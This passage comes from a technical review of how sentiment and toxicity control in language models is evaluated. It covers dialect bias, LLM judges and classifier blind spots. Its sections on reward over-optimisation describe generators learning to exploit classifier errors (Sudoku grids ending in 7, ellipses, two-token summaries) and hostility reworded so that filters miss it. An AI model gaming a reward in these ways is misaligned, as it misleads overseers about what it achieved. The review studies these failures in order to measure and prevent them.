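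Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, had a cleaner comparison, because each of their tweets in African-American English had an equivalent in white-aligned English. They detoxified a mid-sized GPT-2 with PPLM, GeDi, further training on non-toxic comments, and an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten texts. PPLM multiplied the model's perplexity on harmless white-aligned tweets by 2.1 and on harmless tweets that mention minority identities by 4.3. As they made GeDi stronger, perplexity on African-American English went from about three times that on white-aligned English to nearly 400 times. They had to set GeDi far below its recommended strength for the main comparison, because at that strength its perplexities were almost infinite. The upper end of the range therefore reflects GeDi breaking down more than it reflects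 normal use.

They also had crowd-workers compare each method's continuations with those of plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect and three workers per example. All the methods produced less toxic text, but more than 80% of the workers found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt. Quality was consistently worse on African-American prompts, where GeDi won the relevance comparison only half as often as on white-aligned prompts. These ratings of quality are less favorable than those from Welbl and colleagues' raters, who saw continuations of ordinary web text. Averaging over prompts like those would hide a loss of quality concentrated in one dialect.

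Xu and colleagues trace the harm to the labelled comments that all four methods learn from. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse online is aimed at minorities, so the names of those groups appear disproportionately in comments labelled toxic. Steering a model away from "toxic" comments therefore also steers it away from the dialect and the names. Xu and colleagues concede that part of the damage comes from training on comments and testing on tweets, but that mismatch would affect both dialects.

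### Human evaluation of sentiment control

For sentiment, the classifier can err in the opposite direction and make control look weaker than it is, because it finds the target sentiment in uncontrolled text more often than human readers do. Dathathri and colleagues tested PPLM with 45 texts for each of two targets, very positive and very negative. Three raters compared four variants in all six pairings, for a total of 1,620 judgements. The raters found the target sentiment in 19.3% of the texts from uncontrolled GPT-2, while a classifier trained on film reviews detected it in 52.2%.

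The difference probably arises because raters could choose "neither", which a two-class classifier cannot do. Since half the texts had each target, a model that ignores the target should score about 50% with such a classifier. Sampling several texts and keeping the best raised the human score to 41.5%, PPLM's updates alone raised it to 39.6%, and the two together raised it to 73.7%. The classifier's scores showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. With 90 texts per variant, the standard error of the 73.7% is nearly five points, even if texts that share an opening are treated as independent.

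When raters compare texts in pairs, their rating of one text depends on the other. In the same paper's test of topic control, raters judged text from the full version of PPLM to be on topic 51.7%, 56.0% or 47.8% of the time, depending on which method's text they saw beside it. Such percentages are therefore safer for comparing two methods within one experiment than for comparing results across experiments.

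Liu and colleagues used 1,200 pairs for sentiment, again with three raters each. When the task was to turn positive prompts negative, the raters preferred DExperts to plain GPT-2 and three other methods in 62% to 78% of comparisons. Both human and automatic evaluations showed that turning negative prompts positive was harder.

Their toxicity test, with 960 pairs, showed a much smaller improvement than the automatic metric did. DExperts had reduced the toxicity probability from 52.0% to 12.8%, but raters picked its text as the less toxic only about 10% more often than they picked GPT-2's. These results are compatible because the automatic metric depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the raters saw continuations drawn at random, most of which were harmless whichever model wrote them. A user who reads one reply at a time would see a difference closer to the one the raters saw.

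Control methods have less room to improve the output of more recent base models. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, used 50 prompts per task and had three crowd-workers rate each output from 1 to 10. They rejected work from workers who gave implausible answers to a few easy test items.

| Model and method | Freedom from toxicity (±0.43) | Positive sentiment (±0.51) |
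|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no control | 6.48 | 7.26 |
| Mistral with DExperts | 7.22 | 7.39 |
| Mistral with FUDGE | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| Mistral Instruct with FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 |
| Mistral Instruct, asked in plain words | 7.86 | 8.11 |
| Continuations written by the first author | 7.92 | 8.04 |

Prompting an instruction-tuned model for a positive or non-toxic continuation did as well as having a person write one. Prompting's lead over FUDGE on the same model is not much larger than the margin of error, though it appears on both tasks. On sentiment, the gains from FUDGE and DExperts over no control are within the margin of error. Even the human text scored no higher than about 8, which suggests a practical ceiling, so small differences near that score mean little.

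People agree more about sentiment than about toxicity. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten people rate each sentence for sentiment and fifteen rate each one for toxicity, on scales from 1 to 7. Alpha was 0.86 for sentiment and 0.68 for toxicity. The toxicity figure is hard to compare with Welbl and colleagues' lower 0.49, because alpha rises when the texts differ more, and these sentences were written to cover a wide range of toxicity, while most detoxified text is mild.

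### Do automatic metrics track human ratings?

The closest studies of this question concern text detoxification in a narrower sense, where the task is to rewrite a toxic sentence while keeping its meaning. Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Manual and Automatic Evaluation for Text Style Transfer*, compared many such systems and found only a weak correlation between manual and automatic scores. The metrics tended to be less reliable for the better systems, which is a problem because the field uses them to choose between its best systems. This is to be expected, because when nearly every output is clean, the remaining differences are small compared with the classifier's errors.

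*Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (Mukherjee, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) measures this relation for rewritten English sentences. The table gives the Pearson correlation with human ratings of whether the style had changed as intended.

| Judge | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4, graded scale | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 0.89 | 0.61 |
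| Llama 3.1 8B, graded scale | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, yes or no | 0.49 | 0.24 |

A graded scale can express more than a yes or no, so it is fairer to compare the classifier with GPT-4's yes-or-no answers. GPT-4 keeps most of its lead in that comparison. The small Llama model does no better than the classifier, so being a language model is not enough to make a good judge. Every judge's correlation with human ratings is lower for toxicity than for sentiment, except Llama's on the graded scale, where both correlations are close to zero.

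Part of the classifier's weakness may be that the usual metric is the probability that the rewritten sentence is neutral, regardless of the original. In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) kept the same classifier but also ran it on the original and on a human rewrite. An output gets zero if it scores as more toxic than the original, and the maximum score if it scores at least as neutral as the human rewrite. Across 16,600 pairs of sentences in nine languages, the new score correlated better with human judgements in every language but English. The human raters had also compared each output with its original, which gives the new score an advantage.

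Even so, language models judged toxicity better than the improved score in every language except Chinese. After Protasov and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters on human ratings, it did best in five of the nine languages, although a model of that size had done very badly for Mukherjee and colleagues. They trained it on the outputs of 14 systems and tested it on six others. But all the systems had rewritten the same 100 sentences per language, so the training data included other rewrites of the test sentences, and the model might do less well on new ones.

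### Can language models replace the raters?

The strongest recent evidence that model judges agree with human readers comes from Vaugrante and Hagendorff. They tested ten models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3, on 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. They paired each model with three prompts and four rating scales, which gave 120 judges for each attribute. On the seven-point scale, a judge's average rating differed from the human average by 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. Alpha between judges and the human average was about 0.96 for sentiment and between 0.91 and 0.94 for toxicity, depending on the prompt.

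The dedicated toxicity classifiers looked far worse. Perspective API rated the sentences 0.82 points too low on average, and Detoxify 1.03. This comparison is unfair because the researchers converted a probability from 0 to 1 into a severity score from 1 to 7. A classifier can therefore correctly place a mildly rude sentence that people rate 3 near the bottom of the scale.

Concern for raters' well-being is also a reason to limit human evaluation of toxic text. In Welbl and colleagues' survey of their raters, 62% said the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic language. Vaugrante and Hagendorff left the most toxic sentences out of their study to protect the raters, so they didn't test the judges on those sentences.

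Against this stands a less flattering record from two years earlier. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, ran 11 models on 20 sets of human judgements and found toxicity and safety among the properties on which models and people agreed least. They used Cohen's kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

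The correction matters when toxicity is rare. Two judges who each flag 8% of texts at random agree 85% of the time, but their kappa is zero. GPT-4o reached 0.49 on ToxicChat, a set of toxicity labels, but scored worse than chance, at −0.24, on the larger version of DICES, a set of safety judgements. The researchers replaced some models' refusals to answer with random labels, but random labels pull kappa towards zero and cannot make it negative. People did poorly on DICES too. A single rater's agreement with the pooled verdict was only 0.27, so models had little shared standard to match.

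Other results fall in between. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators on a 5% sample was 0.66 for offensive or hateful content and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. The newer models tested by Vaugrante and Hagendorff may be better judges than GPT-4o, but their task was also easier because they rated single sentences spread across the scale rather than whole conversations.

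How researchers compute agreement can flatter the judge as well. They commonly compare the model with the average of many raters and compare the raters only with one another. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbot answers, reports higher agreement between judge and people than among the people, and attributes this to averaging, which smooths out individual noise. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let r be the correlation between any two raters. One more rater of the same quality would then correlate with the average of k others at

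r · √k / √( 1 + (k − 1)r )

If the correlation between two raters is r = 0.5, the correlation between one extra person and the average of 15 raters is 0.68. A model exactly as good as that person would appear to beat human agreement by 0.68 to 0.50. The model should instead be compared with a single person, each measured against the average of the other raters. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found the same distortion for models judging code summaries and commit messages. Pooling the labels often made the models seem to match or surpass people on items where the people disagreed.

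The choice of rating scale can also bias the judges. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, changing only the scale shifted a toxicity judge's average by up to 0.93 points. The worst scale, from −3 to 3, made judges overrate toxicity, probably because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than as the middle of the range. Longer prompts that explained each value reduced the problem. No model was best under every design, and GLM-5.3 ranked first under four of the toxicity designs but ninth under two others.

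A constant bias does little harm when one judge rates two methods, because it cancels when their scores are compared. It matters when two papers use different judges, whose ratings could differ by as much as 1.08 points on toxicity. A bias that depends on the kind of text is worse, because a control method may change the kind of text produced. All the models that Bavaresco and colleagues examined agreed with people more closely on human-written text than on machine-written text, and controlled generation produces only machine-written text.

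Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend averaging the ratings of two or three different models. Averaging three reduced the deviation from human ratings by more than a third. But the models' ratings matched each other even more closely than they matched the human ratings, with an alpha of 0.96 for toxicity between models, which suggests that the models share some errors that averaging won't remove. Only human labels can reveal those errors, but in an analysis of language-generation papers that Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite, fewer than 8% of the studies that used a language model as judge checked its ratings against people's.

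A judge of strongly detoxified text needs to be tested on harmless text, because high agreement with people on sentences spread evenly from polite to abusive is weak evidence of its false-positive rate on text that is 99% harmless. At a false-positive rate of 2%, a language model's flags would be wrong as often as those of the classifier in the table above. Measuring a toxicity of 1% requires a false-positive rate well below 1%. If a judge flags none of n texts that people have found harmless, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.5% requires about 600 such texts. They should come from the controlled model itself and include the dialects and names of groups on which earlier classifiers failed.

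## What happens when the same classifier is both reward and judge?

When the same classifier guides generation and judges the output, the reported success rate tends to be too high, because a method that searches for high scores finds texts the classifier overrates as well as texts that deserve their scores.

### How selection picks up errors

Suppose a text's score is its true quality Q, such as how positive a careful reader would find it, plus an error E. Suppose also that Q and E are independent and that each follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The score then has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41 units. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the highest-scoring of 16 texts raises the score by an average of 1.77 × 1.41 ≈ 2.50 units. Because quality and error vary equally,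 only half of that rise, 1.25 units, is an improvement in true quality.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. When both means are zero, texts with score s have an average quality of

s · Var(Q) / ( Var(Q) + Var(E) )

If the variance of the errors is only a quarter of the variance in quality, 80% of any gain in score reflects better quality. Drawing more texts doesn't change this share, but it widens the gap between the gain in score and the gain in quality. In the equal-variance example, best-of-64 raises the score by 3.31 units and quality by 1.66. Testing the classifier on ordinary text would not reveal the problem, because its errors average zero on that text.

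A held-out classifier helps to the extent that its errors differ from the guiding classifier's. If the two sets of errors are independent, the held-out classifier gives the best-of-16 winner an average score of 1.25, which is correct. If they have a correlation of 0.6, it gives 1.25 + 0.6 × 1.25 = 2.00. The researcher then sees a gap of 0.50 between the classifiers, although the guiding classifier's score is 1.25 too high.

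### When more optimisation makes the text worse

In this model, average quality always rises with the score, but by less than the score suggests. Quality can stall or fall if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than in a bell curve. Suppose a classifier scores 999 texts in 1,000 exactly right. The remaining text contains a phrase that adds an enormous amount to its score, and the amount varies so widely that the text with the largest error gets the highest score regardless of quality. With 16 draws, such a text rarely turns up, and the top-scoring text's quality averages 1.74 units. With 100 draws, the average is 2.27. With 1,000 draws, there is a 63% chance that the top-scoring text is one with a faulty score, and average quality drops to 1.19. By 5,000 draws, it is almost zero, which is the base model's average. If the phrase also makes a text worse,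 average quality ends up below the base model's.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when a reward has heavy-tailed errors, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward despite a KL penalty while being no better than the base model. With light-tailed errors, loosening the penalty lets the best model reach arbitrarily high quality. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed. A classifier's probability can't exceed one, so its errors are bounded, but errors in its log-odds are not. Once most candidates score above 0.99, though, tiny differences in probability decide which one wins, and those differences may be mostly error.

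The best-known measurements of quality rising and then falling come from Gao and colleagues and date from the GPT-3 era. Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the researchers used most of them to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing after the gold score had begun to fall. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gold score followed

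best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how fast it wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is half of what it would be if β were zero. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data on up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

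Bell-curve errors in the proxy cannot explain a fall in quality, so Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar declines in methods that train directly on preferred and rejected texts, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods when quality was measured by GPT-4's preferences, and correcting for length did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) objects that earlier studies took the proxy as given, and it treats the amount of preference data and the permitted divergence as two separate budgets.

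### How a 99% accurate classifier can fail

High test accuracy offers little protection against reward gaming. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* using Sudoku, where a program can check every answer. They trained a small classifier on a million completed grids, half of them labelled valid. Those labelled valid included 500 invalid grids they had planted, which were the only grids in the data that ended in 7. The classifier labelled 99.3% of test grids correctly, but it also accepted all of another 1,000 invalid grids that ended in 7.

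They then trained a generator by reinforcement learning, using the classifier's probability as the reward. Soon about 85% of its grids ended in 7. The average reward rose above 0.8, but the share of valid grids stayed below 15%, compared with 74.7% for a generator trained only to imitate the positive examples. If the classifier had also been the judge, the researchers would have reported a success rate of more than 80%.

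The flaw can arise even when the labels are correct. In a translation experiment, expert annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses as free of error, so the reward for writing "..." was close to its maximum. After training, more than three-quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 23.1 before this training and no higher than 21.0 after it. In another run the favoured word was "conduct", and the model wrote that countries "conduct the evidence" of a virus. Gaps in the classifier's training data can also cause failures. One classifier that checked whether summaries were faithful was trained on none shorter than seven tokens. When it was used to train a summariser, more than 90% of the resulting summaries were at most two tokens long.

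Pang and colleagues used small models and, in the Sudoku tests, deliberately flawed data, so their results show that such failures can happen but not how common they are. Sentiment and toxicity classifiers have similar weaknesses. A toxicity classifier that wrongly flags the names of minority groups rewards a model for avoiding those names. Sentiment control can favour a whole subject, as when the positive expert of Liu and colleagues turned nearly every text towards films. Distinct-n scores may barely fall after such a collapse, since a model can write about the same few subjects in varied words.

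### The toxicity experiment of Singhal and colleagues

Singhal and colleagues' experiment is unusually informative because they reported results from two judges at every strength of control. They steered two diffusion models, MDLM and SSD-LM, towards toxic text with Feynman–Kac steering, which repeatedly copies promising unfinished texts and drops the others. One judge was the classifier that guided the steering, the RoBERTa model of Logacheva and colleagues. The other, which was not used for steering, was a larger multilingual model from a 2024 competition on text detoxification.

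Each run produced 300 texts of 50 tokens from the usual 15 openings, and the reported rates are averages over three runs. The control strength λ was 10. For MDLM, the sampler drafted four completions of each unfinished text (16 in the improved version) to estimate its reward. For SSD-LM, the improved version used a learned reward, which was a copy of the guiding classifier trained further on noisy text.

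| Model and method | Toxic, guiding classifier | Toxic, held-out classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MDLM, no control | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MDLM, best-of-4 | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| MDLM, best-of-8 | 3.7% | 10.8% |
| MDLM, 4 particles | 23.0% | 29.0% |
| MDLM, 4 particles, 16 drafts | 37.0% | 40.2% |
| MDLM, 8 particles | 53.4% | 48.3% |
| MDLM, 8 particles, 16 drafts | 64.7% | 51.7% |
| SSD-LM, no control | 0.4% | 1.2% |
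| SSD-LM, 8 particles | 25.0% | 29.7% |
| SSD-LM, gradients of the learned reward | 36.5% | 40.3% |
| SSD-LM, 8 particles, learned reward | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| SSD-LM, 4 particles with those gradients | 55.6% | 56.3% |

The paper's introduction gives the rise from 0.3% to 64.7%. The held-out figures, 1.9% and 51.7%, are a safer guide to what a reader would find, and the effect is still very large. The two classifiers also rank all seven MDLM settings in the same order. For SSD-LM, their rankings differ only on one close pair (eight particles with the learned reward, and the learned gradients without particles). Particle steering therefore beats best-of-n under either classifier.

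Particle steering can also exploit the classifier's errors more than best-of-8 can. Raising the rate from 0.3% to 64.7% requires a KL divergence of at least 3.1 nats, while best-of-8 can't exceed 1.2. The gap between the judges should therefore be larger at the strongest settings.

For MDLM, the held-out classifier flags more texts than the guiding one at low strength, and fewer only with eight particles. A difference in thresholds alone cannot explain this reversal, because if the two classifiers ranked texts identically, the one with the lower threshold would flag at least as many texts at every strength. They must therefore rank some texts differently. At the strongest setting, the guiding classifier flags 64.7% of texts as toxic, and at least a fifth of those (13 percentage points) are not toxic according to the held-out classifier.

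That does not establish which classifier is right. Steering may have found harmless texts that the guiding classifier scores too high for toxicity, or real abuse that the held-out classifier misses. Fixed error rates don't fit the results, so the relation between the two classifiers must have changed as control grew stronger. If the guiding classifier were always right, and the held-out one caught 79% of toxic texts and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the rest, the held-out rates would match the first and last MDLM rows. But for four particles, these error rates predict a held-out rate of 19%, and the actual rate was 29.0%.

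Gains on the held-out classifier shrank as the guiding classifier's score rose. The first 14.0 points on the guiding classifier, from 23.0% to 37.0%, brought 11.2 points on the held-out one. The next 16.4 points brought 8.1, and the last 11.3 brought 3.4. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but thresholds may account for part of it. A classifier with a lower threshold flags texts that are only mildly rude, so its count rises and levels off earlier. Human ratings could distinguish between these explanations. The SSD-LM results are also a reason for caution, because the two classifiers agree almost exactly there, at about 56%.

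Agreement between the two classifiers doesn't prove that the guiding score is sound, however. Logacheva and colleagues trained their classifier on Jigsaw's English comments. Singhal and colleagues describe the held-out classifier's training data only as a multilingual mixture of toxicity datasets. That mixture may include some of the same comments, and the research teams behind the two classifiers overlap. If both classifiers learned to give the same words too much weight, a method that used those words would score better on both.

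### A natural experiment in self-judging

Kanai and colleagues' tests of AISP, their random-vector search, show the effect of self-judging more directly, although AISP targets helpful and harmless answers, not sentiment. They compared AISP with best-of-n at 1,024 texts per prompt, using three language models and two sets of prompts. The reward model UltraRM steered both methods in half of the comparisons, and another reward model, Eurus, steered both in the other half. According to the paper, UltraRM scored the final answers.

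When UltraRM was both reward and judge, AISP beat best-of-n by an average of 0.53 reward points. When Eurus was the reward and UltraRM the judge, the average lead fell to 0.20, and it was smaller in each of the six matched pairs. GPT-4, which was not the reward in either case, preferred AISP's answers to those of best-of-n by about five percentage points in both. The larger lead under UltraRM therefore did not come with a stronger preference from an outside judge. Each preference figure comes from only 100 prompts in three trials, so the comparison could have missed a modest real difference.

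AISP's main reported result is an improvement of up to about 40% over best-of-n, based on a rise in UltraRM's score from −2.38 to −1.39. The percentage means little because the zero point of such scores is arbitrary. In that comparison, GPT-4 preferred AISP 51.3% of the time and best-of-n 42.0% of the time.

### The circular use of Perspective API

In toxicity research the problem extends beyond single experiments, because researchers have used Perspective API both to label training data and to score the models trained on that data. A model that has learned Perspective's errors scores well on such a test.

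DExperts was trained on human labels, although Hartmann and colleagues give it as an example of a method trained on Perspective's labels. According to the DExperts paper, Liu and colleagues tuned the toxic model on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had called toxic, and the non-toxic model on about 1.4 million comments that none had called toxic. One rival method in that paper did use Perspective's scores to select its training data, and continued GPT-2's training on the least toxic 2% of a web corpus. DExperts is still indirectly linked to its judge, because its training comments came from a Jigsaw competition and Jigsaw also built Perspective. The labels and the judge therefore probably reflect the same idea of toxicity.

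| Experiment | What steered the text | Automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts, toxicity | Models tuned on human-labelled Jigsaw comments | Perspective API |
| DExperts, sentiment | Models tuned on film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment (SST-5) | Classifier trained on the two-class version (SST-2) |
| Quark, toxicity | Perspective API | Perspective API |
| Quark, sentiment | Classifier trained on SST-2 | The same classifier |

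The sentiment test of DExperts has a less obvious overlap. The judge was not used for steering, but it was trained on many of the same sentences as the steering models, because its training set (SST-2) and theirs (SST-5) are both versions of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

*Quark* uses the same classifier as reward and judge for both sentiment and toxicity. Its toxicity probability was 3.5%, compared with 12.8% for DExperts and 36.0% for the model trained on clean web pages. Neither rival had optimised the judge's score directly, so the comparison favours Quark. The rivals' scores also came from the earlier paper, and Jigsaw may have retrained Perspective before Quark was scored. The fairest comparison is with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also used Perspective as its reward and had a toxicity probability of 4.4%.

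Human raters saw smaller differences. They judged Quark's text less toxic than the text of the model trained on clean pages in 12% of comparisons, and more toxic in another 12%. Quark and PPO also tied at 12%, although the paper's summary ranks Quark ahead of every rival. A tie does not prove that Quark had exploited Perspective. If every text were equally likely to be toxic, 36.0% and 3.5% would mean that about 1.8% and 0.14% of texts were toxic, a difference that raters comparing single texts could hardly detect. On prompts from a story-writing dataset, which Quark had not trained on, raters did prefer its text to the clean-page model's, by 16% to 10%.

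For sentiment, human raters largely agreed with the classifier that had served as both reward and judge. When the aim was to move away from negative text, they found Quark's output more positive than GPT-2's in 58% of comparisons and less positive in 4%. Against DExperts, the figures were 32% and 18%. A result may therefore be true even though using one classifier for both roles makes it unreliable.

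### When the classifier is the true objective

Using the same classifier as reward and judge is reasonable for researchers who develop training algorithms. They can define the classifier's score as the true objective, so its mistakes no longer count as errors. A method that finds an odd phrase with a score of 0.99 has then succeeded, and the score is a fair measure of the optimiser.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used a released sentiment classifier as both reward and judge in its film-review experiment. The paper introduced DPO, a method that trains a language model on pairs of texts, one preferred to the other, without first fitting a reward model. The researchers tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews and had it complete 25,000 openings of two to eight tokens, four times each. The four completions of each opening made six pairs, or 150,000 pairs in total, and the classifier determined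 the preferred text in each. For comparison, the researchers also trained a separate reward model on the pairs and optimised a language model against it by reinforcement learning.

The classifier could then measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence. With a human judge, a poor result could mean either that the algorithm was weak or that the classifier had given it the wrong rewards. Treating the classifier's scores as the truth removes the second possibility. It also makes over-optimisation visible, because the reward model fitted to the pairs only approximates those scores, and researchers can use the classifier to check any output. Gao and colleagues' gold model served the same purpose.

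Later papers kept this design. *SparsePO* (2024) recorded reward and divergence every 100 training steps, and *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* repeated training with six strengths of KL penalty. Plotting both quantities matters because methods end up at different levels of reward and divergence. In *SparsePO*, a DPO variant called DPOP stayed close to the original model, while another, SimPO, moved further away and got more reward. Which is the better optimiser depends on how much divergence is allowed.

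If we accept this reply, the results don't measure sentiment as readers perceive it. The DPO researchers replaced their first models with larger ones partly because the rewards had been "somewhat inaccurate", and rewards can be inaccurate only by a standard outside the classifier. The method that best optimises a declared objective also may not be the best when the classifier stands in for people. In the example with the faulty phrase, a search over 5,000 texts gets a far higher score than a search over 100, but produces much worse text. In the experiment by Singhal and colleagues, the guiding classifier's rate of 64.7% is therefore a fair measure of how well the sampler pursued its target, but the held-out classifier's rate is better evidence of how much toxic text it produced.

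### Which remedies help?

A held-out judge is the easiest safeguard for measuring sentiment or toxicity. It works best when both its training data and its architecture differ from those of the reward classifier. In the Sudoku experiment, a second classifier trained on the same million grids would probably have learned to accept a final 7 too, whereas one trained on freshly labelled grids would not. Separate data don't guarantee independent errors, since two groups of annotators can share a misconception about a dialect. The judge also shouldn't be used for tuning. If researchers try 16 settings and report the one with the highest held-out score, they are selecting for that classifier's errors too, though far less strongly than a method that searches thousands of texts.

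Combining several classifiers into one reward can reduce the effect of their individual errors. In the equal-variance example, averaging four classifiers with independent errors raises the true gain of best-of-16 from 1.25 to 1.58 units. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the gain is only 1.39. Taking the lowest of the four scores is stricter, because a bad text gets a high reward only if all four classifiers overrate it. Either way, scoring takes four times as much compute, and no classifier used in the reward can still serve as a held-out judge.

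KL limits keep the text close to the base model and therefore closer to what the classifier can handle, but the same limit can permit very different amounts of exploitation. Suppose the base model writes a certain exploitable phrase once in a million texts. Best-of-8, whose KL divergence from the base model is at most 1.2 nats, can make the phrase at most eight times as common. A model trained under the same limit could put the phrase in about 11% of its texts, if it differed from the base model only in how often it used the phrase. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, and its effect resembled stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Pang and colleagues used KL penalties throughout and still got ellipses and repetitive translations.

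Early stopping avoids the falling part of the curve if one knows where the peak is. The guiding score keeps rising, so it can't be used to find the peak. A held-out classifier can, but choosing the stopping point with it influences the result, so it should not also be the final judge. For MDLM, a held-out classifier would not yet have given a reason to stop, since the last step still added 3.4 points, but it would have shown that most of the apparent progress had ended.

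Fresh human labels can repair the reward itself. Pang and colleagues recommend having people label the model's latest texts and adding them to the classifier's training data, so that overrated texts are included with correct labels. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds β · d · log k to the final gold score. This offsets losses from unfamiliar text, but not those from selecting texts that score well because of random error. They assume that α and β stay the same from round to round.

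People need to label far less text for an evaluation. Checking ten outputs would have been enough to show that the Sudoku generator was failing, since more than 85% of its outputs were invalid. Detecting a subtler failure takes a larger sample. If readers labeled 200 texts from the strongest MDLM setting, treated as independent, they could estimate the toxic share to within about seven percentage points, enough to distinguish 64.7% from 51.7%.

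## How do classifiers cope with adversarial text and text unlike their training data?

A classifier's accuracy on a test set holds only for text that resembles the test set. Text can differ from the test set for three reasons. It may come from a new source, as when a classifier trained on forum comments scores a language model's output. Someone may have altered it to fool the classifier. Or a control method may have drifted towards producing it because the classifier misjudges it.

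A control method can exploit a classifier's errors even when nobody intends an attack. Someone trying to evade a toxicity filter searches for text that scores low but that readers still find abusive. A detoxification method searches only for text that scores low, so any text that would suit the evader also meets the method's criterion. It usually finds harmless text, which is far more common than disguised abuse. After an abusive prompt, though, the base model's most likely low-scoring continuation may be the same hostility in politer words. Studies of text from new sources and of deliberately altered text are therefore useful even to researchers who expect no attacker, because they show which errors a control method could drift into exploiting.

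### Text written by language models

*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts that six language models wrote about 34 identity groups. Some of the prompts bypassed the models' safeguards. Human annotators labelled each text as hateful or not. Hate speech, which attacks people for belonging to a group, is narrower than toxicity, so the error rates may differ for toxicity in general.

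The detectors generally did better on this model-written text than on human comments. Perspective API's F1 was 0.82 on the model-written texts and 0.68 on the human ones. But its score was 0.88 for GPT-3.5 and only 0.62 for GPT-4, partly because profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's. Perspective correctly passed 82% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46% of GPT-4's.

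Of the six models, OPT is probably the closest to those used in control experiments, because it had no instruction tuning. Perspective's F1 on OPT's texts was 0.72. Annotators agreed least about these texts, with an alpha of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for GPT-3.5, so some of the detector's apparent errors are on texts that people disagree about.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) confirmed most of these findings in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*. They also generated new texts with recent models. GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS wrote nothing hateful, even when the prompts tried to bypass their safeguards, so their texts can reveal a detector's false alarms but not its misses. The replication also showed that the choice of threshold matters much more for some detectors than for others. Perspective's F1 fell steeply on either side of its best threshold, while Detoxify's hardly changed.

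### Hostility without hostile words, and the reverse

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services on four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. The table shows Perspective's results, with the last column giving the probability that a hateful text scores higher than a harmless one.

| Dataset | Kind of text | Hateful texts missed | Harmless texts flagged | Correct order |
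|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long comments, explicit hate | 20.9% | 3.3% | 97% |
| HateXplain | Short posts, explicit hate | 20.6% | 42.3% | 70% |
| SBIC | Human text, implicit hate | 55% | 21.8% | 74% |
| ToxiGen | Partly machine-written, implicit hate | 75.4% | 1.2% | 83% |

Perspective does best on Civil Comments, which is also a source of Jigsaw's competition data. On ToxiGen, where the hostility is mostly implied, it misses three-quarters of the hateful texts. Amazon's service also misses more on ToxiGen, 51.9% compared with 8.1% on Civil Comments. Perspective still ranks 83% of ToxiGen pairs correctly, so a lower threshold would catch some of the texts it misses.

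At these rates, a detoxification method could appear to succeed without removing any abuse. Suppose it turns 100 explicit attacks into 100 implied ones. If Perspective misses 20.9% of explicit attacks and 75.4% of implied ones, the number it flags falls from about 79 to 25. *SoftHateBench* (2026) reports that current moderation systems still fail on subtle hostility that complies with platforms' policies.

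The error rates depend partly on imperfect labels. When Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues reread a sample of the errors, they judged 13% of Perspective's false alarms to be hateful and 11% of its misses to be harmless.

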